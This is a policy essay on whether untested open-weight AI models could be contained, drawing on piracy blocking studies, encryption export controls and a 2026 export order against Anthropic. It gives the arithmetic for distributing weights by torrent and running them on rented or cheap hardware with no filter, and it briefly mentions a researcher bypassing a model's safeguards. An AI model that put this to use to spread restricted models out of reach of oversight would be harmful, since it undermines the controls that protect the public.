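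Torrents are also legal, and Mistral has used them for ordinary releases. In September 2023, the company announced its first model by posting a magnet link on Twitter, as 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*. It did the same that December with a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B. *Mixtral of experts*, by the programmer Willison, reports that a full description and an open licence followed three days later. When Mistral released another model in April 2024, *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b* (Willison, 2024) called this the company's standard procedure. A testing mandate could have covered all three releases, because Mistral published them under its own name and has its headquarters in Paris.

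### How long a large model takes to copy

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte. Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table applies the same arithmetic to other models, including the 14.5-gigabyte Mistral 7B, whose size comes from pnote.eu's *Link drop is all you need*. The calculation assumes a constant full-speed connection, which is rare in practice.

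| Model | Size | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Download at 100 megabits per second | Uploading one copy at 20 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 GB | 2 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87 GB | 12 minutes | 1.9 hours | 10 hours |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 281 GB | 37 minutes | 6 hours | 1.3 days |
| One trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
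| Kimi K3 at 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 2.6 days | 13 days |

Uploading is often the bottleneck, because many home connections send data much more slowly than they receive it. Torrents get around this by making every downloader an uploader too. Suppose someone with a gigabit connection shares the one-terabyte model with N people, each of whom can upload at 20 megabits per second. The minimum time for everyone to get a copy is about

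T = N × F / (s + N × u)

where F is the file's size in bits, s is the first person's upload speed and u is each downloader's. With 1,000 downloaders, T is 4.4 days. If the first person had to serve all of them alone, it would take 93 days. With 10,000 downloaders, T rises only to 4.6 days, while serving them alone would take two and a half years. An anonymous uploader therefore does not need a data centre to reach thousands of people.

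A torrent lasts as long as the connected peers have every piece between them. Very large models are harder to keep available because a seeder gives up a terabyte of disk space and a good deal of bandwidth, usually for no reward. Each quantised version has a different hash, so its users form a separate group and cannot help share the others. Interest also fades when a better model comes out.

If ten seeders are each online a fifth of the time, at random times, at least one of them is online 89% of the time. With three seeders, the figure drops to 49%, which is still enough for a patient downloader. After the last seeder leaves, anyone with a copy can restart the torrent. A ban might keep a torrent available for longer by giving people a reason to keep sharing it, as happened with a program for copying DVDs.

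### Banning a program and the links to it

In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he knew only by pseudonyms broke the encryption on film DVDs. Their program, DeCSS, could copy a film to a hard drive, and hundreds of websites soon offered it. American law bans offering the public tools that break copy protection, and eight film companies sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, for offering the program on his website.

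In January 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the site to stop posting DeCSS. The site complied, but it kept linking to copies elsewhere and urged readers around the world to mirror the files. By July it listed nearly 500 addresses. In August, in *Universal v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan banned the links too. He expected the ban to matter mainly for copies on foreign sites, because the studios could sue American sites directly.

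Judge Kaplan worried that such bans could discourage ordinary linking, so he required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the program was on the other site, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked to it in order to spread it. On appeal, in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech but held that the government may regulate what the code does. It upheld the ban on posting DeCSS and on knowingly linking to it.

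This test would work well for magnet links. If Congress made it illegal to distribute a model that had failed its tests, a court could punish someone who posted the magnet link to spread the model, while sparing a journalist who mentioned it. The law could also apply to websites that collect such links.

But the ruling did not get DeCSS off the internet. Supporters printed the code on T-shirts, and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen. The studios still did well, because they needed most customers to keep buying discs and most did. DVD sales kept growing for several years.

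### Removing files and removing routes to them

The best-known actions against pirate sites targeted Megaupload and The Pirate Bay. Megaupload stored about 25 petabytes of files, most of them pirated, on its own servers. In January 2012 American prosecutors charged its operators and seized its web addresses, and police in New Zealand arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom.

*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) reviews two studies of the closure. One found that it raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. The other found that box-office revenue rose for large films and fell for small independent ones.

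The Pirate Bay holds only links to torrents. Swedish police seized its servers in 2006, but it was back within days, and it stayed in operation after four men behind it were convicted in 2009. Its whole index is easy to copy, and in 2012 a user fitted magnet links for about 1.6 million torrents into a 90-megabyte file. After Kino.to, a German site that linked to pirated films stored elsewhere, was shut down, its users moved to other pirate sites, new link sites appeared, and legal viewing did not increase.

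Danaher and colleagues' explanation is that closing Megaupload destroyed the source files, while the other actions removed only a convenient route to them. Removing a model from a hub also deletes stored files, but it would probably be less effective than closing Megaupload because a model is easier to replace. Megaupload was hard to replace because it held so many films. A refused model of one terabyte is 25,000 times smaller than that collection, and anyone with a copy can put all of it back online.

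### The British blocks

British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites since 2011. Usually, the provider's system does not translate a blocked site's name into the numerical address that a browser needs. The blocks do not remove any files. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking between 2012 and 2014, of one site, then 19, then 53. The same six providers, with 98% of the market, had to carry out the order each time.

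For the 2014 round, the researchers obtained records from a company whose software logs the browsing of people who agree to take part. The records covered 24,620 British users from August 2014 to February 2015. The blocks applied to nearly everybody, so there was no unaffected group to serve as a control. The researchers instead compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand. A person who had never used them lost nothing, while a daily user lost a lot. In simplified form, their model for each user and month was

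log(expected visits) = a + b × after + c × (after × earlier use)

Here *a* is the user's own baseline, "after" is 1 once the blocks are in place and 0 before, and "earlier use" is the user's monthly visits to the blocked sites before the blocks. *b* captures changes that affected everybody, such as the growing popularity of Netflix. *c* shows whether heavier users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than lighter users.

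For paid streaming services, *c* was 0.0104, meaning that each additional monthly visit to a blocked site before the order led to about 1% more visits to legal services afterwards. The figure was 1.7% when the researchers included only people present for all seven months. Across everyone who had used the blocked sites, this amounts to an increase of 7% to 12%.

| Year | Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid legal services |
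|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 (The Pirate Bay) | Down 80% to 95% | Up at other torrent sites | No lasting change |
| 2013 | 19 | Down 80% to 90% | Down at file-storage sites, but not at torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 2014 | 53 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7% to 12% |

In 2012 users of The Pirate Bay moved to other torrent sites. The heaviest users cut their visits to The Pirate Bay from 231 a month to 12, but their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. When many sites disappeared at once, people had to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and hope it was free of malware, and some paid for a subscription instead. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, because in 2013 it should have reduced visits to torrent sites as well.

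The gains were small, amounting in 2014 to about one extra visit to a legal service per affected person every four to six months. The blocks brought in an estimated 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers a month.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The study followed people for only three months after each round. Visits to other pirate sites had begun to fall before the 2014 blocks, so the researchers decline to say how much of that drop the blocks caused. Their research centre receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, although they report that the association had no control over the work.

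### Newer studies

TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes a study of site blocking in India and Brazil by some of the same researchers. In India, blocking 380 sites in 2019 raised visits to legal services by 8.1%, and a second round of 173 sites raised them by 3.1%. In Brazil, blocking 174 sites in 2021 raised visits to legal services by 5.2%, but visits to unblocked pirate sites also rose.

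Closing a single pirate site may sometimes increase visits to legal services, though as a rule it achieves nothing. Brazilian police closed MegafilmesHD, the country's most popular pirate streaming site, in November 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) tracked 2,557 Brazilians for three months before and after the closure. Affected users made 20% more visits to similar pirate sites, but also 6% more to Netflix. Men, city dwellers and professionals were more likely to find another pirate site, while students and unemployed people were the least likely to start paying. The closure may have mattered because the site was unusually convenient, with an interface and subtitles in Portuguese.

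Other researchers found less benefit for legal services. Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024), in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, worked with a large telecommunications company and found that blocking reduced internet traffic, their proxy for piracy, but did not significantly raise spending on the legal services they examined. TorrentFreak reported in *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* that the traffic did not noticeably rebound, but searches for "VPN", "proxy" and "DNS" jumped when the blocks began, and the researchers concluded that some users had learned to get around the blocks. Few people in the country studied used Netflix or similar services at the time, which may be why legal viewing hardly changed.

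The least settled question is how long the effects last. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) quotes a Dutch study in which 70% to 72% of people who downloaded from illegal sources did not respond to the blocking of The Pirate Bay. The Dutch researchers wrote that the effects of legal action against file sharing typically fade after about six months. Marcus and colleagues find no rigorous recent estimate, and are sceptical of blocking in general.

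The company behind NordVPN commissioned their report, and a French court had ordered NordVPN to block pirate sports streams. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argues instead in *Blocking Access to Foreign Pirate Sites* (2025) that blocking works without harming legitimate business or free expression, and urges Congress to adopt it. *From Anti-Piracy to Cybersecurity* (2024), which compares four Southeast Asian countries, also reports good results from Indonesia's swift and systematic blocking.

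These findings conflict less than they seem to. Blocking sharply reduces use of the blocked sites and moves a minority of users to legal services if good ones exist, but a core group finds other ways to pirate.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

Copyright enforcement succeeds if it deters most people. A studio that wins back a tenth of its lost customers has made money, even if the rest go on pirating. But a rule against catastrophic misuse can fail if a single group gets a copy of the model.

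Suppose five groups want a refused model for an attack, and enforcement has an 80% chance of stopping each one from getting it. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. To bring it down to 10%, enforcement would have to stop each group about 98% of the time. None of the blocking studies shows a rate close to that among committed users. In the 2014 British data, the 122 heaviest users of the blocked sites cut their visits to pirate sites by about 70% but still made 78 a month.

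Film companies also have a financial reason to search for illegal copies, hire lawyers and keep blocking lists up to date, because they lose sales to piracy. Nobody has a comparable stake in suppressing a model like Kimi K3, whose developer wants people to copy it. A government would itself have to pay for the searching, and keep paying after public attention had moved on.

Its job would be easier in a few respects, because there would be far fewer refused models than pirated films, and hashes and provenance tests could identify many of the copies. But even copyright owners don't pay the full cost of enforcement. In the EU, as Marcus and colleagues point out, internet companies pay to carry out the blocks, so copyright owners have little reason to keep their requests narrow.

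Broad blocking requests can do a lot of damage. In March 2025 a Belgian court let the sports broadcaster DAZN add addresses to a blocking list without further approval, and set fines of €100,000 a day for companies that failed to comply. OpenDNS, an American service that translates site names into addresses, withdrew from Belgium for about three months. Italy's Piracy Shield system requires providers to block illegal sports streams within 30 minutes. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) warns that such fast blocking is riskier when it targets a numerical address, because unrelated sites may share it.

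The problem would be worse for models. Most of the material on a pirate site is illegal, but nearly all the models on a hub such as ModelScope would be lawful. A provider that blocks by site name cannot block a single page, so to block one model it would have to block the whole hub.

The last difference concerns legal alternatives. Illegal viewing of films in the EU fell from 2.6 visits per internet user a month in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023, and illegal music use fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Marcus and colleagues attribute most of the decline to cheaper and more convenient legal services. Their figures don't cover television piracy through special apps and boxes.

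For ordinary uses of AI, this is encouraging. Netflix has to compete with free films, but a tested open-weight model can be as free as an untested one. If tested models are about as good, most companies have little reason to risk using one that failed testing. If the best free model failed its tests, as could easily happen with a Chinese release, they will be much more tempted to use it. No legal alternative will satisfy someone who wants a model because it can find and exploit software flaws without refusing, since that ability is what makes it fail.

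### Business users and attackers

A legal ban would probably keep most established companies away from refused models, as Meta's copyright claims did with LLaMA, and blocking would add a little to that effect. The studies followed individuals and households, so they are only indirect evidence about companies, but a company with a reputation to lose is probably easier to deter than someone downloading a film.

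Blocking would mainly catch employees who download a model without checking its status, and small firms that have never heard of the list. The British results suggest that a government would have to act against several sources at once and keep the list current. It would do better to first ask each hub to remove the model, and to block a whole site only if it existed mostly to distribute refused models.

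Blocking would do very little to stop attackers. Internet providers can block the sites that list magnet links, but a magnet link is short enough to send in a text message, and the peers who hold the file are spread across ordinary home connections. A delay of a few days could still give defenders time to fix some software flaws, but it would help much less with a pathogen, because a country cannot develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

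## Encryption export controls and code already published

Copyright owners act against a file only after it is public. In the 1990s the American government tried to act earlier with encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It treated publishing encryption software on the internet as an export that needed a licence.

### Encryption as a munition

Governments were the main users of strong encryption during the Cold War, and the United States listed it as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Anyone exporting it needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Exporting it without a licence could lead to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

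By the early 1990s companies wanted encryption in ordinary software. The State Department usually let them export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French student, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser this way. It took about eight days on some 120 workstations and two supercomputers. The American version used 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

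In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave the public strong encryption for email and files. A friend posted it on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and marked the posting "US only". The tag did not force the computers that relayed messages to keep the program in the country, and PGP soon spread abroad.

In 1993 customs investigators began looking into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. He had not sent the program to anyone overseas, and no court had decided whether posting software on the internet counted as exporting it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then Zimmermann no longer controlled the supply, because volunteers in New Zealand, the Netherlands and elsewhere had helped write version 2.0 and released it from outside the United States in September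 1992. Americans could legally download it but needed a licence to export it.

The rules also did not restrict printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed version 5.0 in 12 volumes totaling more than 6,000 pages and legally shipped them to Europe. More than 70 volunteers spent about 1,000 hours scanning and correcting the pages, then released a working program.

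### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence to do so, and he sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for him, two to one.

The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Officials could refuse a licence on vague national-security grounds, with no firm deadline and no proper review in court. The majority therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that they lacked the safeguards *Freedman v. Maryland* requires. It stressed that it was not treating all software as expression. The dissenting judge saw source code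 mainly as a way to control a machine.

This ruling never became a precedent because the full court withdrew it that September to rehear the case. The court sent the case back to the trial court after the government changed its rules.

*Junger v. Daley* produced a lasting ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which by then handled encryption exports, said he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code but would need a licence to post the same code online. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which also communicates only to people who can read it. But it added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

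### Why the controls ended

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. Ordinary technical information could leave the country freely once it was public, but the encryption software he transferred could not, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001).

In January 2000 the department gave up most of this control. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review. People who posted source code for anyone to download no longer needed a licence, and only had to email the department the code's address or send it a copy.

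By then the availability of foreign encryption products had weakened the security argument for the controls. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 such products from 35 other countries in 1999. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption to take payments. More than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill to lift most of the controls.

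The free-speech rulings probably mattered most for published source code. The White House announced the change in September 1999, four months after the panel ruled for Bernstein, and keeping the old rules would have risked a defeat in the Supreme Court. But no court forced the change, and business pressure would probably have freed commercial products anyway. The 179 AI companies that signed the letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models are a similar lobby.

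### What the controls achieved

After 1991, anyone who looked for strong encryption could get it, but the controls still kept it out of most ordinary products sold abroad for several years. Netscape and Microsoft complied because they had offices, staff and government customers in the United States. Most of their users kept whatever encryption came with the software. This presumably made foreign messages easier for the NSA to read, though the public record doesn't show how much easier.

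This harmed American users too. Some ended up with the weak export version, and software continued to support its short keys long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into using these keys, an attack known as FREAK.

Delaying encryption in ordinary products by a few years was of some use to an intelligence agency that wanted to read as many messages as possible. Like the piracy blocks, a similar delay would do much less to stop the few people determined to get a dangerous model.

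Officials had a similar experience with 3D-printed guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for printing a plastic pistol, which people downloaded about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take them down under the munitions rules, but copies remained on The Pirate Bay. Defense Distributed sued on free-speech grounds, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, without deciding whether they were constitutional. The government settled in 2018 by agreeing to allow publication, but several states persuaded a judge in Seattle to block this. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has controlled online files that are ready to feed into a machine that makes a gun. Officials could write a similar rule for weights, but it would bind only people whom American law can reach.

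### How export law treats published technology now

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical information. Published software and information normally fall outside them. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. The section makes exceptions for some encryption software and for the gun files.

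Most open-weight releases fit this definition, though some licences limit redistribution, and the department could argue that models under those licences are not published. The status of leaked models is less clear. Meta sent LLaMA only to approved applicants, so it had not published the model in this sense before someone posted the torrent. But the regulation does not require the owner to be the one who publishes, so a person who later shared the leaked file abroad could argue that it was already outside the rules.

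#### The January 2025 rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put some model weights on the control list for the first time. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally refuse, except for exports to 18 allies and partners, which often would not need a licence if the company met security conditions. The rule did not restrict ordinary paid access to models over the internet.

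The bureau also claimed power over some foreign models. If a laboratory abroad trained a closed model above the threshold on chips made with American technology, the weights fell under American export rules. On paper, a Chinese company would have needed the US government's permission to send such weights to a partner in Brazil, but could have published them without it.

The bureau exempted published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, and thought the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, small research groups could study them, and small companies could build translation tools on them. NTIA had advised the government in 2024 to keep collecting evidence on open weights and compare it with set thresholds. The bureau said it would continue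 to monitor the risks.

The factual reasons for exempting published weights are weaker now. Kimi K3 may have passed 10^26 operations, and Moonshot says it performs close to Fable. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that the exemption undercut the rule from the start, because some of the most powerful models were already free to download. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) gives the practical case for the exemption, that nobody can contain weights after publication.

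K3 would also have affected American companies through another clause. The bureau did not control closed models that were less capable than the best published one, since there was little reason to steal them. Each strong open release therefore freed more closed models from control. If K3 matches Fable, publishing it would have removed the reason to control Fable's weights under this rule.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. The rule was still legally in effect, but the department was acting as if it did not exist. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier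 (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to formally rescind it by September 30, 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than it had in its abandoned rule. A letter that Anthropic received on June 12 required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

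The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department cited two authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

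Testing did not protect Anthropic from the order. The company says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch. Reddie reports that an Amazon researcher then found a way around them and that Amazon's chief executive told officials. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thought the technique could make a cyber weapon work.

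On June 26 the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with the partners' and Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff, senators complained that the two sides had settled the matter out of public view and noted that shares in a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the order.

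#### Is using a model an export?

The order's weakest legal point was its treatment of remote use as an export. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau found that using software on someone else's server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, and that bill would be unnecessary if the bureau already had the power.

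The department could reply that access to a model gives away the technology because users can distill the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers that engineers can sometimes recover the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the finished program as an export of the source code.

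Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they were lawful.

#### Why the order would not work on published weights

Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. That does not mean the department could have sent Moonshot a similar letter on July 28, the day after K3's weights came out. The military-intelligence regulation covers only items subject to the export rules, and published software is not. Moonshot also made K3 in China, so American jurisdiction would have had to depend on the chips used to train it. The stated purpose, keeping a model away from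 Chinese military intelligence, also makes little sense for a model that is already in China.

Even a valid order would have had little effect. Anthropic could obey within hours because it could switch off Fable and Mythos for every user, but Moonshot could not switch off other people's copies of K3.

The department has a better chance of stopping an American company before it publishes. The weights of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 are not published technology until Meta releases them, and officials could argue that posting them would export them to every country at once. Meta would reply that the regulations allow people to publish unclassified technology, and that the bureau accepted in January 2025 that this applies to model weights.

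### Exports and imports

Export rules cover what leaves a country, so they don't apply to Chinese weights coming into the United States. The encryption controls had the same gap, and Americans could freely download the version of PGP that foreigners had written. A rule on imports or transactions would fit better. Executive Order 13873, the supply-chain order that Fedasiuk would apply to hubs, covers acquiring, importing, installing and using foreign technology, so it could apply to a free download. Harvard Law Review considers the order a poor basis for the action against Anthropic because it targets imports. That focus on imports makes it a better fit for Moonshot.

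The order is legally vulnerable because it relies on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Lawyers for a hub could argue that a free file of weights is information, like a film or a dataset, while the government would call it a working tool. Congress could settle the question by statute. Blacklists and bans on dealing with particular Chinese firms raise some of the same questions.

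Leading models are also harder to make than encryption software. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics, so foreign versions were bound to appear. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can do it. Regulators therefore have fewer people to watch before publication than they did under the encryption rules. They lose that advantage once the weights are published, although weights are too large to export as printed books, as Zimmermann did with his source code. Printed at four bits per weight, with 5,000 characters on a page, K3 would fill about 560,000 volumes of 1,000 pages each.

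### Are weights speech?

No court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. Two recent First Amendment rulings involving AI concerned other questions. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's answers as speech. GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic’s First Amendment Rights* reports that in August 2026 another federal judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights by blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. That ruling was about retaliation for the company's own statements.

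EFF, a digital-rights group that backed Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results, study how a model works and build on it, and Bernstein wanted to do much the same with Snuffle. The Sixth Circuit protected source code even though code also makes a machine do something, and the court that banned links to DeCSS accepted that code is speech. EFF somewhat overstates the 1990s record when it credits its encryption challenge with helping to establish that code is speech, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling in that case.

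One argument against treating weights as speech is that people don't write or read them. The judges who sided with Bernstein relied on the fact that cryptographers explain their ideas to one another in source code. A person would learn almost nothing directly from reading K3's weights. Researchers learn from weights by running experiments on them, but they also learn that way from bacteria, which aren't speech.

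The courts will probably give the publication of weights some protection while letting the government regulate what a model can do. Under the usual legal standard, the government must have an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A requirement to test for hacking ability fits that standard fairly well, since breaking into a network is an act. A requirement to test for biology risks is harder to defend, because the danger lies in the information the model gives people. Either requirement would be much more likely to survive in court if it had fixed criteria, a short deadline and a quick appeal to a judge, unlike the kind of open-ended licensing that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected.

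Moonshot could not raise these arguments over a release from Beijing, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want to download, study or host K3 could sue instead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The government would cite the court's 2025 decision upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. But the justices relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data, and weights run on a user's own machine need not send any there. A testing rule that covered only Chinese models would therefore be easier to attack than one that applied to every model.

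## Cloud companies that run large open-weight models

Officials can do little about weights once a developer has published them, but a large model is useless without a machine big enough to run it. Most people rent such a machine or pay a company that has one. American companies run much of this business, and so far they have mostly competed to offer Chinese models quickly.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

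DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Nine days later Microsoft added it to the catalogue of its Azure cloud (Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025)). BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 models now available on AWS* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had added it by the end of the month, and The Stack noted that Google had quietly done the same. None of them needed DeepSeek's permission, because R1's licence allows commercial use. On March 10 AWS began running R1 as a managed service, in which customers send text and get answers without managing any servers (AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025)). Amazon said that thousands of customers had already deployed the model in other ways.

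Cloud companies have since begun to offer Chinese models routinely. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced a batch in February, all from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team. Kimi K3 was on Microsoft's platform by July 30, three days after Moonshot published the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reports that Microsoft handles customers' identities and billing, while Fireworks, the inference provider that hackers breached in October, runs the model.

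These companies had no legal duty to test a model before listing it, but they took some precautions. Microsoft officials said R1 came with "automated red teaming, content safety integration, and security scanning", as Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. AWS had a filter that screens customers' questions and the model's answers. The Stack read AWS's January announcement as making the filter compulsory, although the wording may have described only the one technical way to attach it. By March, Amazon only recommended using the filter.

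Filters are useful because some Chinese models refuse few harmful requests. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, one DeepSeek model complied every time CAISI asked it for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all such requests. But three days, or even nine, is very little time to test whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen.

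### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed to run a model is roughly

memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working space

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes, so one trillion weights take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. The working space holds the conversation so far and the results of intermediate calculations.

Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. At exactly 4 bits each, its 2.78 trillion weights would take up 1.39 terabytes. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, an average of about 4.5 bits per weight, because some parts use 16 bits.

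AMD (2026), a chip maker, calculated how K3 fits on a server with eight of its MI355X AI chips. Each chip holds about 205 gigabytes of weights, which fills 71% of its memory. The total exceeds the model's 1.56 terabytes because each chip needs its own copy of some parts. A conversation of the maximum length, about a million tokens, adds about 15 gigabytes per chip, which still leaves room for other overheads. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips also have enough memory, but K3 needs 16 of the older B200.

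K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token. For each token it picks 16 of 896 groups of weights, called experts. This greatly reduces calculation but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded.

Eight chips are enough to run one copy of the model. A company that wants to serve many customers needs more, and Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64.

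### Renting, buying or making do

These costs are estimates because chip prices change quickly. Renting one of the newest chips plausibly costs $5 an hour. At that rate, an eight-chip server costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. Buying the server probably costs around half a million dollars. Moonshot's own service and OpenRouter sell access to K3 for $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, according to Thunder Compute, which rents out chips. A customer with a rented server would have to generate about 740 tokens a second around the clock to match the $15 price.

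An ordinary business therefore has good reason to buy answers from an inference provider. An attacker who wants no filter and no record of their questions could rent a server for about $960 a day. Many criminals could afford that, but a cloud company would have to accept them as customers.

Someone who wanted to avoid cloud companies could use cheaper hardware. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, a user's post on Hugging Face, proposes running K3 on an older server with two processors and a lot of ordinary memory, which is much slower than an accelerator's memory. The post's opening gives no measured speed, but memory speed sets an upper limit. The server has to read all of K3's active weights, about 58 gigabytes, for each token it writes. The fastest memory it supports delivers about 410 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about seven tokens a second.

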